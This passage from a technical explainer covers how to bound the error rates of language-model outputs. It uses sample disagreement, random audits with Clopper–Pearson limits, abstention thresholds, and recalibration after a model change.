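Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-Coder R1 had similar error rates, but disagreement between programs exposed errors on 30 percent of the affected tasks for Opus and 75 percent for DeepSeek. For Opus, the minimum of 0.3 percent is about a twentieth of the true error rate, and the error rate was nearly the same when its programs all agreed. Llama 3 8B made over three times as many errors, but when its programs all agreed, they were wrong less often than those of Opus. Llama's programs probably agreed mainly on the easiest tasks.

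Ranking all 16 models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. An operator without an answer key could use disagreement to choose between models that differ widely in accuracy, but would not know how often the chosen model is wrong.

Sampling more programs and raising the temperature exposed more errors. The detection rate for GPT-4o on HumanEval rose from 33 percent with two programs per task to 70 percent with ten and 82 percent with fifty. Going from ten programs to fifty raised the cost from $4.45 to $22.21. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 56 to 76 percent.

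If 299 independently drawn pairs of programs for a task all match on randomly chosen inputs, the disagreement rate D is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This result puts no upper limit on the error rate E, because all the programs could share a mistake.

### A maximum from an audit

To put an upper bound on the error rate, someone has to check answers that the score did not flag. Suppose a system answers 100,000 questions a day and draws ten samples for each. On 95,000 questions all ten samples match, and on the other 5,000 one sample differs from the rest. The system's average disagreement is 0.01, the same as for the strong model above.

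The operator picks 300 of the 95,000 unanimous outputs at random, and a reviewer finds no errors. If r is the true error rate among unanimous outputs, the chance of such a result is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 percent when r is 0.0099, so the operator can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the unanimous outputs are wrong. With 95,000 unanimous outputs a day, there could still be up to about 950 unseen errors a day even if the audit finds none. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

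Now suppose the reviewer finds three errors. The best estimate of r is 1 percent, and the 95 percent limit is the value of r at which three or fewer errors would turn up only 5 percent of the time. For n outputs and k errors, this is the r that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) rʲ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from n. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson limit. For three errors in 300 it is 2.56 percent, or about 2,450 errors a day. The matching lower limit is 0.27 percent, so the audit also shows that there are probably at least 260.

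| Unanimous outputs checked | Errors found | 95% upper limit | Unseen errors a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 950 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.57% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.56% | 2,450 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.69% | 1,600 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 100 |

Figures in the last column are rounded to the nearest 50. Very low limits require a lot of checking. To show that there are at most ten unseen errors a day, a reviewer would have to check about 28,500 outputs and find no errors.

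The choice of formula matters when errors are rare. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give both the Clopper–Pearson limit and a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. With no errors in 300 outputs, the Hoeffding limit is 7.1 percent, about seven times the Clopper–Pearson limit.

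The limit applies to the average error rate over all unanimous outputs, so the rate in a single category can exceed it. If only 15 of the 300 outputs concern tax law and all 15 are right, the error rate on tax law could still be as high as 18 percent. An operator who cares about a particular subject has to draw a separate sample from it.

Reviewers can also miss errors. If they notice only 80 percent of them, finding none in 300 answers allows an error rate of up to 1.24 percent instead of 0.99. Reviewers should check each answer against a reliable source, because a wrong answer that a strong model repeats ten times is likely to sound plausible.

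The operator can then state the risk for the whole system. If the audit found no errors and reviewers correct every split answer, at most about 0.95 percent of the answers that reach users are wrong. If nobody reviews the split answers, the maximum is about 6 percent, because all 5,000 could be wrong. Auditing the split answers too would narrow this range.

### When abstaining helps

Many systems abstain when samples disagree, either withholding the answer or passing the question to a person. Suppose 950 of the 95,000 unanimous answers are wrong, along with 50 of the majority answers to the 5,000 split questions. Abstaining on the split questions removes 50 of the 1,000 errors and 5,000 of the 100,000 answers. The error rate among the remaining answers is still 1 percent, so withholding 5,000 answers at random would work just as well.

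If 800 of the 1,000 errors were on split questions instead, abstaining would lower the error rate from 1 to 0.21 percent. The number of split questions is the same in both cases, so the operator can only tell which case applies by grading samples of answers to the split questions and to the rest. Low precision is a common problem when errors are rare, and even in the better case 84 percent of the withheld answers are right.

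Agreement has no threshold stricter than unanimity, so only another kind of check can lower the error rate among unanimous outputs.

Dong and Shinnou propose a procedure that uses graded answers to set the threshold for any uncertainty score. The operator picks an acceptable error rate, such as 1 percent, and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the grades. For each threshold, the procedure computes an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that threshold would accept. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit within the acceptable rate. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) earlier used the same kind of limit to choose a threshold.

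The more thresholds an operator tries, the more likely it is that a lucky sample will make one look safer than it is. Dong and Shinnou's proof therefore divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds and 95 percent overall confidence, showing an error rate below 1 percent takes 528 accepted answers without an error, compared with 299 for a single threshold. Their step-by-step algorithm leaves out this correction, so an operator who wants the guarantee should follow the proof.

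If no threshold meets the target, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable, which is likely for a weak model whose answers vary widely. Showing an error rate below 5 percent with a single threshold requires at least 59 accepted answers, all correct. A model that is unanimous on 1 percent of questions would have to answer about 5,900 questions to get 59, and a single error among them would be enough to miss the target.

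By contrast, when a weak model repeats a wrong answer, the system accepts it. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 52 percent of all GPQA entries, and the model was wrong on 48 percent of high-agreement entries. Knowing that its samples agreed therefore lowered the estimated risk by only four percentage points.

In both situations, the overall error rate may be as informative as the score, and it is easier to estimate. If a reviewer grades 50 randomly chosen outputs and finds 40 wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from 66 to 90 percent. That is enough to rule out using the model without review, and the estimate requires only one sample per question.

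Abstention can still make a weak model useful if its correct answers are more consistent across samples than its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 500 of 10,000 questions correctly, and 200 of the correct answers but only 20 of the wrong ones reach an agreement of 0.8. If a system accepts only these 220 answers, about 91 percent of the answers it gives are correct, but it leaves almost 98 percent of the questions unanswered.

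### Setting the threshold again after a model change

A threshold that worked for one model may not work for its replacement. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee assumes that the graded answers and later ones come from the same model, the same sampling method and the same mix of questions. An audit of unanimous outputs has the same limitation.

Althoubi measured how a detector performs when moved from one model to another. His six-signal classifier, which he calls a selector, estimates the probability that each answer is right. He fitted it on MATH-500 and tested it on the other four benchmarks. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy.

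| Selector fitted on | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

On Olmo-3, the calibration error was 0.097 for the model's own selector and 0.343 for Gemma-3's. When predicted probabilities differ from actual accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points, a rule such as "accept answers that are at least 90 percent likely to be right" is unreliable. The ranking of answers suffered much less, with an AUROC of 0.837 for Gemma-3's selector and 0.870 for Olmo-3's own. An operator who checks only the AUROC after changing models could therefore miss the calibration problem.

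The damage varied. For example, the Qwen3 selector was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own selector. The operator cannot know in advance which changes will be harmless, so they need a new set of graded answers for each new model.

Changing how a model runs can have a similar effect even when its weights stay the same. In the selectors that Althoubi fitted to single models, agreement had a weight of 1.94 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and 1.02 with it on, so the same rise in agreement counted for about half as much with reasoning on. The larger Qwen3 model showed a similar difference. Althoubi noticed this pattern after settling on the analysis and fitted each selector only once, so the finding is tentative, but it is a reason to repeat the audit after turning reasoning on or off.

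Operators also use thresholds to decide which model should answer a question. Ding's routing system answered at best 36 percent of GPQA questions correctly, less than the 40 percent from always using GPT-4.1 mini but slightly more than the 34 percent from random routing.

On its own, the largest of the three models answered only 33 percent of the questions correctly. A perfect router, which picks a model with the right answer whenever there is one, would have reached only 44 percent. Routing could therefore have added at most four percentage points to GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy. An operator could have found this out before building the router by grading each model's answers to the same questions.
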